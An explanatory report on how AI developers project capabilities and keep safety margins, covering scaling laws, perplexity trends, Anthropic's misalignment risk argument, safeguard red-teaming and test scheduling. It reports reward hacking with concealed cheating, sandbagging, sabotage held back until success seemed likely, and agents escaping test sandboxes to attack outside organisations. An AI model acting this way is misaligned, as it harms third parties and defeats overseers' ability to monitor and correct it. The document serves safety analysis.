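Time horizons and index scores come from models that already exist. Scaling laws let a developer project the performance of a model that it has not finished training. They relate the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, to the computation used in training. A common form is

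*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The developer trains several small models in the same way, measures their losses and finds the values of *E*, *A* and *α* that fit best. It then enters the compute planned for the large model.

Suppose three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and have losses of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.14. If the fitted floor *E* is 0.5, the removable part of the loss is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.64, so it falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 1,000 units should then have a removable part of 0.512 and a total loss of about 1.01. To predict when a model will reach that loss, the developer also has to forecast growth in compute. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's illustration, a further tenfold increase takes just over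 a year.

This gives the developer a loss but not a list of abilities. To predict abilities, the developer needs a second curve, fitted to earlier models, that relates loss to success on particular tasks. Comparisons of public language models give some support for such curves. Average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as models get better at compressing text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. But an average is easier to forecast than a single skill, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

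Scaling laws also help developers check whether a test result is surprising. In METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that the measured capabilities were consistent with trends in effective training compute. If the model had done much better than expected for its compute, OpenAI would have had reason to look for a breakthrough that might also put the next model above the trend. If it had done much worse, METR might have suspected that its test had failed to draw out the model's full ability. METR did not independently verify the assurance, and outsiders generally can't, because developers keep the necessary data private.

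The method works best when the large model is trained the same way as the small ones. A better algorithm or different training data can shift the whole curve, and the developer then has to train a new set of small models. Post-training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, can add abilities that the pretraining loss doesn't capture.

### OpenAI's perplexity data

Developers can also track the loss of finished models over time, which doesn't require knowing how much compute each one used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published such a record for his company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that rival developers should track the same measure. He wrote that the release would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

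OpenAI measured each base model, the version that exists before post-training, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in the test set, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

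*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

This average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 37% at a value of 0.99 and about 47% at 0.76. The table pairs this probability with the abilities that OpenAI associates with each level, as described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reported |
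|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities expected, of unknown kind |

Researchers at METR fitted two straight lines to data from 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper edge of the range that Pachocki singles out, would take about 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

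The later rate covers well under a year, so extending it even a few months is risky. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automated research. If a few large investments produced most of the gain, progress could slow once their benefits run out. Growing help from AI would speed it up. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations.

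OpenAI's data also include a long period in which a developer that set its alarms by perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose roughly ninetyfold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, mostly because of post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

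Scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer. Microsoft suggested that developers might need to measure bits per byte of text instead.

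The test data are also narrow. OpenAI's figure covers only its own code, so a model could get much better at predicting virology papers with little change in its score. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia et al., 2023) criticises the habit of reporting one perplexity figure for a mixture of different kinds of text, and introduces a benchmark that measures 546 domains separately.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that include perplexity and to exceed them only after reaching concrete milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. A perplexity limit would be simple to measure within one company, but it would need a second trigger for gains made after pretraining. Otherwise, a developer could greatly increase a model's abilities without exceeding the limit.

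### Sudden gains in one dangerous skill

All four methods mostly track general ability, and a smooth general trend can hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. Someone following speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the 2015 scores quite well, but could not have known from those scores that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

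In a more recent case, OpenAI researchers had been giving open mathematics problems to their models for more than a year. When they moved to a model at about 0.76, it began producing one result after another on long-standing questions. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He thinks a similar change is plausible in AI research, where it would affect a developer's safety margin much more.

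A model's test score can jump suddenly even when its underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the model's chance of completing each step rises gradually. At 90% per step, it completes the whole attack 0.5% of the time. At 97% it succeeds 22% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. Evaluators who record only completed attacks will see almost no successes and then a rapid rise. They can see the improvement coming if they also score individual steps.

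A general capability trend can look normal despite a jump in one dangerous skill, and the usual reply is that developers also run tests of specific skills, which can detect the jump. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it measured the model's time horizon and also gave the model two software projects, each of which METR estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, although one attempt got noticeably further than GPT-5 had. METR also looked at other benchmarks and searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

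This reply works well for skills that developers know to test, but less well for unfamiliar ones. Pachocki says OpenAI may not be testing today for the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70. Even with a specific test, developers still need to project forward, because the result applies only to the model tested.

The better approach is to project each dangerous skill separately, using tests that give partial credit, and to use the general trend mainly to decide when to test again. Because recent trends are much faster than long-run ones, a cautious developer would schedule tests based on the fastest rate of progress that the evidence plausibly supports.

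## Carrying an earlier safety judgement over to a new model

A developer can compare a new model with an older one that it has already tested thoroughly, instead of extending a trend. It argues that the older model was safe enough and that the new one differs little in the ways that matter, so the earlier judgement still holds. A comparison takes much less time than a full evaluation, which is attractive when a new version has just finished training and staff want to start using it.

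Anthropic designed its 2025 pilot risk report to allow comparison with later models. It studied Claude Opus 4 especially closely, then listed the conditions a later model would have to meet for the same conclusions to apply. It left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release, since a new model would have no such record. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Written conditions let outsiders check a decision like this, whereas without them a developer can dismiss any differences it finds as unimportant.

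### What the comparison depends on

The earlier judgement has to be right. The developer needs thorough test results for the older model and a record of its use since then with no sign that the tests missed something. Such signs can turn up late. In August 2026, Anthropic raised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Any later judgement that relied on the February rating needs the same correction.

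The new model also has to resemble the old one in its abilities, its tendencies, its training, and the tools and access people give it. Similar test scores are weak evidence of this if both models score near the maximum. Anthropic had this problem with Model 2, its unreleased internal model. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier Risk Reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

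Tests that do still register improvements can differ in how large an improvement they show. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the general index, AECI, which is little more than a month of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the remaining gap, which is a substantial change for the risk from automated research.

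Tendencies are harder to compare than abilities, because two models can behave alike in most situations and very differently in a few. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The altered model cheated more often when it had a score or a grader to satisfy, and it often tried to hide the cheating when told that someone would check for it. It still looked well behaved in other situations, so a comparison limited to those would have found the two versions almost identical.

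Even if the two models are similar, the earlier judgement carries over only if a small difference between them doesn't cause a large change in risk. Developers can look for evidence of this in a long series of earlier models, where small changes in training and ability led to small changes in behaviour. But this record cannot rule out a large change in the next model.

### Anthropic's case against severe hidden misalignment

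Anthropic relies on this kind of comparison when it assesses misalignment. The first evidence against sabotage in its February 2026 Risk Report was the company's experience with prior models. The April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview included the same evidence, even though that model was about five months ahead of the company's capability trend. The August 2026 report, which covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, develops the argument furthest. Anthropic described Model 2 as slightly more capable overall.

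The misalignment section covers the case where a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, including deliberately doing poor safety research, planting weaknesses that would help future misaligned models, escaping from the company's control, undermining research at other AI developers, and undermining decisions in major governments.

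Anthropic then divides the risk according to the kind of misalignment behind it. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent if it would appear only under particular conditions. As the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic treats the risk from each kind as a product:

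*risk* = *P* × *H* × *U*

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the harm expected if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report rates these quantities in words. Its argument consists of eight claims.

| | Anthropic's claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing | In tests, they are bad at reasoning without leaving a trace and at disguising their actions |
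| 2 | Known misalignment causes little expected harm | The bad behaviour seen so far looks like excessive effort to complete a task |
| 3 | Severe, unknown and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models did not show it, and training or testing would probably reveal it |
| 4 | Severe, unknown and context-dependent misalignment causes little expected harm | Similar reasons, with less confidence, and current models would struggle to carry out the harm |
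| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need many attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | The company relies more on such misalignment being unlikely in the first place |
| 7 | The eight routes to catastrophe cover the risk well enough | Anthropic thought carefully about other routes |
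| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately is low | It would be difficult to do undetected, and few people would have a motive |

The first argument for claim 3 is a comparison with earlier models. Anthropic saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in them and thinks it would have noticed any. It trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in similar ways, so it expects them to behave similarly. Three other arguments support the claim. When researchers deliberately trained models to be badly misaligned, the misalignment was easy to spot. A model would be unlikely to start misbehaving only after deployment, with no sign during training. Anthropic's alignment assessments, which examine a model's behaviour for signs of misalignment, also offer many chances to catch it, even if the model sometimes recognises that it is being tested.

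This argument depends heavily on claim 1, because a clean record doesn't show that earlier models were safe if they could have hidden any misalignment. Weaker models were probably worse at hiding it and a more capable model may be better, so the clean record is most convincing for the models that worry Anthropic least. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it could be wrong about covert abilities, and that many of its other claims would then fail too.

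Mowshowitz accepts claim 3 on the assumption that Model 2 is like other Claude models in this respect. He thinks Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models too much weight. He rejects claim 6 because, if Anthropic had failed to detect pervasive misalignment, it would probably have failed to prevent the harm too. He also thinks a list of eight dangers that Anthropic has prepared for is poor evidence about dangers it has not imagined.

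The arithmetic behind claim 5 is more reassuring, within limits. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if all 50 happen where nobody is monitoring, the chance is zero. Anthropic also accepts that it may struggle to notice a model that is quietly doing worse work than it could.

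Another limitation Anthropic names is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz takes this more seriously than Anthropic does, and explains how it could happen. A capable model with bad intentions might hold back while an attempt would probably fail, then act once it expected to succeed. Suppose a model would attempt sabotage only if it estimated its chance of success at more than 50%. Three successive versions estimate 25%, 35% and 45%, and all behave well. The fourth estimates 55% and attempts sabotage, even though its ability rose no faster than before and the earlier versions' behaviour gave no warning.

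Anthropic now reviews a model before its staff start using it widely, but most or all of the evidence then comes from earlier checkpoints, so the review is itself a comparison with an older version. For Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use in parts of the company with better controls, which is a sensible way to gather direct evidence before relying more on the comparison.

When Anthropic raised its rating to "low", it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". "Low" seems to be the minimum rating the evidence allows. The comparison gives some reason to expect Model 2 to behave like its predecessors, but the case for carrying the earlier judgement over weakens as covert ability increases, and Anthropic finds that ability hard to measure.

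### When small changes add up

A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up in small steps. Suppose a developer runs a full test on a model, which scores 85 points, then treats any version that gains less than 3 points over its predecessor as essentially unchanged. Each new version gains 2 points. The third version reaches 91, past the alert threshold of 90, and the eighth reaches 101, past the capability threshold of 100. The developer never runs another full test, even though it measures every step correctly, because no single gain reaches 3 points.

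If it had instead compared each version with the last fully tested model, the second version would have been 4 points ahead and triggered a full test at 89.

Some of the eight comparisons might also be wrong. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all eight are right.

Risk ratings in words can hide a gradual change in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) put the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low (though not negligible)". In April, the company kept the "very low" label for Mythos Preview but judged the risk to be higher than for previous models, as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rating for Mythos 5 in June was again "very low", after Anthropic corrected a summary that had called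 it "low". It became "low" in August and stayed there for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Because Anthropic has not strictly defined where "very low" ends, several increases in risk could fit under that label.

Anthropic's rule for new alignment audits partly addressed this problem. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned to audit any model significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report before releasing it publicly. Like its rule for updates between reports, this kept small increases in capability from adding up indefinitely. But each new report reset the baseline, so a model could in principle enter a report largely on the basis of a comparison with an earlier model, then become part of the baseline for later ones. Staff could also usually begin using internal models temporarily before the audit was complete.

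In October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal that contained this rule while it considered which alignment goals would work best. It may well continue the audits, since it still reports alignment assessments, but the goal no longer commits it to a particular trigger for them.

The company has also stopped routinely checking a representative sample of training data and rewards for consistency with its published principles for Claude's behaviour. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later rerun found nothing either. Dropping a check that duplicates others is reasonable, but carrying a judgement over assumes that training has not changed in important ways, and this check could have detected such a change. Occasional reruns would keep some of that benefit with less work.

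### Safeguard tests also go out of date

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. When a developer tests a classifier, a smaller model that blocks dangerous requests and answers, the result applies only to that version and configuration, against the attackers who took part. The developer may assume months later that the classifier works equally well, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, new attack methods can make a safeguard inadequate even if the model it protects has not changed.

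A safeguard can also provide less protection when the model behind it improves. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a thousand may still do so when connected to a more capable model, but each answer that gets through could be more useful to an attacker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. To carry over the earlier judgement, Anthropic needed evidence about both the filters and the new model's biological abilities.

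Anthropic regularly pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to provide help it should refuse. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could match or beat all the participants in these bug bounties combined, at least against its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027.

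It announced success in October 2026. Staff had compared an automated red-teaming system, which attacks the safeguards to find weaknesses, with bug bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The goal in both was to get answers to the same eight questions past three generations of biological weapons classifiers, which gave 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

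So a developer that had judged these classifiers by the bounty results alone would have overestimated their strength. Only the attackers differed between the two tests. Real attackers may not have a tool as good as Anthropic's, which makes the bounty results a fair guide to some present threats, but they could get one without the company knowing.

The evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself, and has yet to publish the fuller account it promised. The 24 results also come from only eight questions, so they are not 24 independent tests. Even so, 23 wins and a tie are unlikely to be due to luck. The speed may matter as much as the score, because a developer that can repeat a strong attack within two days can test every new version of a classifier before using it.

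Time and information also affect what human testers find. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with the American and British government institutes that test its models. Anthropic found that sustained collaboration let outside teams learn its systems well and uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. A safeguard that survives a short test by newcomers may therefore fail a longer one.

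Anthropic promises to keep its protections as rigorous as they are now, but says in its roadmap that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. A safety margin based on an old safeguard test therefore needs extra room for attacks that have improved since then, even if the developer has changed nothing.

### Protections that were not working

An old test result describes a safeguard that was once in place, but developers have sometimes relied on protections that were missing or did not work as they assumed. For example, bioweapon filters were missing from Anthropic's exchanges with contractors. Two such discoveries in July 2026 concerned isolated test environments, which are supposed to let a model attempt dangerous tasks without reaching outside systems.

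The first involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment it believed was isolated, but the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

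OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It had assumed that its models were working in simulations with no access to real targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet in three cases and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

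Anthropic had the transcripts throughout that time. The Office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter also highlights that, in one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The false assumption that the environment was isolated was therefore dangerous partly because the model shared it.

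These incidents weaken Anthropic's argument about misalignment in two places. Claim 5 depends on monitoring that catches at least one of many harmful attempts, but the company missed three real intrusions until another developer's failure prompted it to look. Mowshowitz makes this objection, and it is strong. Anthropic had also argued, based on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, that severe misalignment would be easy to notice. It became less confident in that argument after the Hugging Face attack, even though the agents involved were OpenAI's.

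Anthropic could reply that it has since reviewed the transcripts and found the problem. That helps with the environments it examined, but a new or updated evaluation may be configured differently. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic now mostly plans as if a model can escape its test environment. A developer that does this can still carry over an earlier judgement about isolation, but it needs a second barrier in case that judgement is wrong, and a check before each run that the environment is isolated.

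## How errors grow until the next check

Projection and comparison both start from an old test result and become less reliable as that result ages. Several kinds of error build up at different speeds, and a short formula can separate them. The formula and the other calculations in this section model the problem but do not measure any developer's actual error. Their numbers are invented unless a source is given.

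### The parts of the error

Suppose a developer last tested its model *τ* years ago (*τ* is the Greek letter tau). The model's true capability is now

*C* = *c*₀ + *gτ* + ½*aτ*² + *ε*

where *c*₀ is the true capability at the time of the test, *g* is how fast capability was growing then, *a* is how fast that growth has sped up since, and *ε* is random variation. The developer knows none of these values. It has a measured starting point *ĉ*₀ and an assumed growth rate *ĝ*, so it estimates today's capability as *ĉ*₀ + *ĝτ*. The safety margin is the threshold minus the capability. The threshold is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the developer overstates its margin by

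(*c*₀ − *ĉ*₀) + (*g* − *ĝ*)*τ* + ½*aτ*² + *ε*

A positive total means that the model is closer to the threshold than the developer thinks.

An error in the starting point stays constant. If January's test scored the model 3 points too low, an estimate based on it is still 3 points too low in June. An error in the growth rate throws the estimate off by an amount that doubles when the wait doubles. Unnoticed acceleration adds an error that grows with the square of time, so doubling the wait quadruples it. This error is easy to miss because it is tiny in the first weeks.

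The error from random variation in actual progress grows with the square root of time. Some months bring more progress than the trend and others less, and these differences partly cancel out, so the typical error only doubles when the wait is four times as long. Luck in the test itself, such as which questions happened to be on it, is part of the starting-point error and does not grow.

The table shows how large each error would be on its own, in points.

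| Source of error | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point 2 points too low | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| True growth 15 points a year faster than assumed | 1.3 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Annual growth rate rises by 15 points over a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Random variation, typically 2 points over a year | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

With these numbers, a developer that tests monthly would gain most from a better test, while one that tests every six months would gain most from a better estimate of growth.

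There is evidence from other technologies that forecasting errors grow in roughly this way. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put themselves at many past dates and forecast the later costs of 53 products, from transistors to Japanese beer. Their model splits each error into a wrong growth rate and an accumulation of random shocks. If the forecaster estimates the rate from the last *m* yearly changes, the average squared error is proportional to

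*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first part comes from random shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. When the rate is estimated from five past changes, the typical error is 2.9 times as large five years ahead as one year ahead. Random shocks alone would make it 2.2 times as large. This pattern matched the real errors well, especially once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good years tending to follow good years. They also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the least predictable, so AI may be especially hard to forecast. But they studied yearly costs, so their results support the shape of the formula and are little help in estimating the size of the errors for AI models.

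### A margin that runs out early

Suppose the hypothetical developer measures a model at 90 points, 10 below the capability threshold of 100. The developer assumes that capability grows by 15 points a year, but it actually grows by 30. For simplicity, assume also that the measurement is exact and growth is steady.

After six months, the developer thinks the model has gained 7.5 points, which leaves a margin of 2.5. The model has actually gained 15 points and is 5 points past the threshold. It crossed after four months, when the developer expected it to take eight. A full test at six months would reveal the mistake, but the model would already have been above the threshold for two months.

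The best models' growth rate on Epoch AI's capability index nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, according to its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. A developer that kept using the old rate would have underestimated their scores by about 3.5 points six months after the change.

The change also seems to have been fairly sudden. When Epoch AI compared different curves on its four measures of capability, two separate straight lines fit best on the three that showed acceleration. A sudden change in the growth rate causes larger errors early on than a gradual one. In the table above, the wrong rate produces an error of 3.8 points after three months, while steady acceleration produces an error of half a point.

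Real progress is also less smooth than these lines. In the model scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has 128.9 points and o1-preview, released five weeks later, has 135.2. That 6.3-point gain equals more than nine months of growth at the old rate. The starting points are uncertain too. GPT-5.2 scores 152, with a confidence interval from 149 to 157, and the upper end is about four months of growth above the central score.

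Developers can watch for a change in the rate, but recognising one takes time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used simulated data to test a method of detecting such changes in a capability index. When every model sped up, a twofold acceleration took two to three months to detect with moderately noisy data, and much longer with noisier data. In the worked example, the developer's error would reach 2.5 to 3.8 points in those two to three months.

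The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in spring 2024, just short of the twofold change needed for an alarm. A lower cut-off would have caught this acceleration but caused more false alarms. An alarm is therefore a good reason to bring the next full test forward, but not to change the estimate before that test.

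AI that speeds up AI research adds a further delay. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated research based on the observed rate of AI progress. Evaluators would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This is easier to audit than a company's opinion of its own model, but the observed rate only reflects help that earlier models have already given. A new model that makes researchers much faster will affect the rate later, through the models they build with it. A developer whose models speed up research should therefore allow for progress to speed up after the last measurement, even if the trend so far is straight.

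### The longest interval between tests

A developer can use the same formula to decide when the next test is due. Let *M* be the measured margin, *R* the reserve that the developer wants to keep at all times and *g* the fastest growth it considers plausible. If it ignores the other errors, the longest interval is

*T* = (*M* − *R*) / *g*

With a margin of 10 points and a reserve of 2, the interval is 6.4 months at 15 points a year and 3.2 months at 30. So the developer in the example should have tested again after about three months.

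To allow for the other errors, it needs the longest *T* that satisfies

*M* − *e* − *gT* − ½*aT*² − *v*√*T* ≥ *R*

Here *e* allows for a starting point that is too low, and *v* allows for a year of random variation. If that variation is typically 2 points, setting *v* to 3.3 covers about 95% of cases.

| What the developer allows for | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| Growth of 15 points a year | 6.4 months |
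| The same, with the annual rate rising by 15 points over a year | 5.3 months |
| Growth of 30 points a year | 3.2 months |
| Growth of 30 and a starting point 3 points too low | 2.0 months |
| Growth of 30, the same starting error and random variation | 1.5 months |

The interval has to include the time to run the next test and act on the result. If that takes six weeks, a developer using the last row would have to start a new round of tests almost as soon as it finished the previous one. It could instead slow the model's development, or strengthen the safeguards so that crossing the threshold would be less dangerous. If the reserve and the starting error together use up the whole margin, no interval is short enough.

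### How much the tests themselves miss

The 3-point starting error in that table was a guess. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how such errors arise.

Bova and colleagues assume that evaluators can rank their tests on a single scale, *y*, by the severity of the danger each one would reveal. The AI model has a true level of danger, *y*ₜ, that the evaluators cannot see. Tests for levels above *y*ₜ never detect danger, so there are no false alarms. At or below *y*ₜ, tests detect danger at a rate *r*(*y*), called test sensitivity, which is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none. The evaluators' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level of danger that any test detects.

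The estimate ends up at or below some level *y* only if every test between *y* and *y*ₜ detects nothing. The chance of that is

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ

This follows from dividing the range into many small steps of width Δ. The chance of detecting nothing in one step is about 1 − *r*(*u*)Δ, and the product of these chances approaches the exponential as the steps shrink.

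The formula is simpler if sensitivity has the same value, *k*, at every level. The chance that the estimate falls short of the truth by more than *d* points is then *e*^(−*kd*), and the average shortfall is about 1/*k*. The average is slightly smaller near the bottom of the scale, where there is less room to fall short. Bova and colleagues define bias as the average estimate minus the true level, so the bias is about −1/*k*, although they describe it as positive.

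Suppose the invented developer's tests have a sensitivity of 0.2 per point. They understate danger by 5 points on average, and by more than 10 points 14% of the time. If a model has reached 105, there is a 63% chance that the tests show it has crossed the threshold of 100. On average, the model will be 5 points past the threshold when the tests first reveal the crossing. At 30 points a year, that is a detection lag of two months even if the evaluators test continuously, and waiting for a scheduled test makes it longer.

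Bova and colleagues simulated two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Danger ran from 0 to 10, rose by 1 in each time step and crossed the threshold at 5. Sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. They then repeated the simulation with sensitivity falling to 0.1 above a danger level of 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests.

| | Average lag, sensitive tests | Crossings missed, sensitive tests | Average lag, weaker tests | Crossings missed, weaker tests |
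|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sensitivity | 0.5 steps | Almost none | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity drops above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% | 1.27 steps | 40% |

When test sensitivity drops, the average detection delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average covers only the crossings that tests detect, and the slowest detections have become complete misses. A developer that judged its tests by their average delay would wrongly conclude that the weaker tests are faster.

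Where evaluators concentrate their tests also matters. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold beyond the level where testing dropped off, both sets of tests missed more than 80% of crossings. When they put most of the testing above level 6 and kept the threshold at 5, the average lag grew by about one step. Evaluators in that case would also have had little warning, because at a true level of 5, a sensitivity of 0.1 gives an average estimate of only about 1. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

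Another simulation represents companies under competitive pressure, which invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back. The estimates improve for a while, because the early tests still cover the dangers that new models reach. They then get much worse just past the threshold. A good early record would be misleading, since it depends on tests that the models are about to outgrow.

The estimator can understate danger but not overstate it, because a test detects an ability only if the model has it. The highest detected level therefore can't exceed the true one, so *c*₀ − *ĉ*₀ in the error formula is always zero or positive, and averaging many estimates doesn't cancel the error out. Repeating the same tests doesn't reduce it, because the paper assumes that they give the same results each time. New, independent tests reduce the average shortfall, halving it if they double the sensitivity.

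Falling sensitivity can also make growth look slower than it is. Suppose a model's true score rises from 80 to 90 while the average shortfall grows from 2 points to 5. The measured score then rises from 78 to 85, a gain of 7 points instead of 10. A developer that projects from these results gets the wrong margin because it starts too low and assumes too little growth.

Real tests can also overstate danger, because an AI model may complete a safe substitute task and still be unable to do the harmful task it stands for. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out sensitivities from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Nobody can therefore look up *k* for a real set of tests and use it to correct a score. Bova and colleagues' mathematical model is more useful as a reason to be suspicious of a low score, especially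 at levels of danger where evaluators have few tests.

### When the warning comes too late

Even a very sensitive test gives no warning if a model gains the dangerous ability before anyone runs the test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions behind developers' plans to stop in time. One is that the gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability is large enough, and tests are frequent enough, for evaluators to catch the sign first. They argue that developers cannot robustly justify this assumption because no method can predict how large the gap will be or whether there will be one.

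In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart distinguish two ways a safety margin can fail. The warning sign and the dangerous ability may both appear between two scheduled tests because the tests are too infrequent, or they may appear at the same time, which leaves no warning period.

Developers can test more often or set their alert thresholds lower. How much this helps depends on how long the warning sign is visible before the danger arrives. If the sign appears *w* points below the dangerous level and capability grows by *g* points a year, this warning period lasts *w*/*g* years. If tests are *T* years apart and the sign is equally likely to appear at any point between them, the chance that a test falls within the warning period is *w*/(*gT*), up to a maximum of 100%.

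| Gap and growth | Warning period | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 3 months | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, 15 a year | 2.4 months | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 points, 30 a year | 1.2 months | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 6 points, 30 a year | 2.4 months | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| No gap | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

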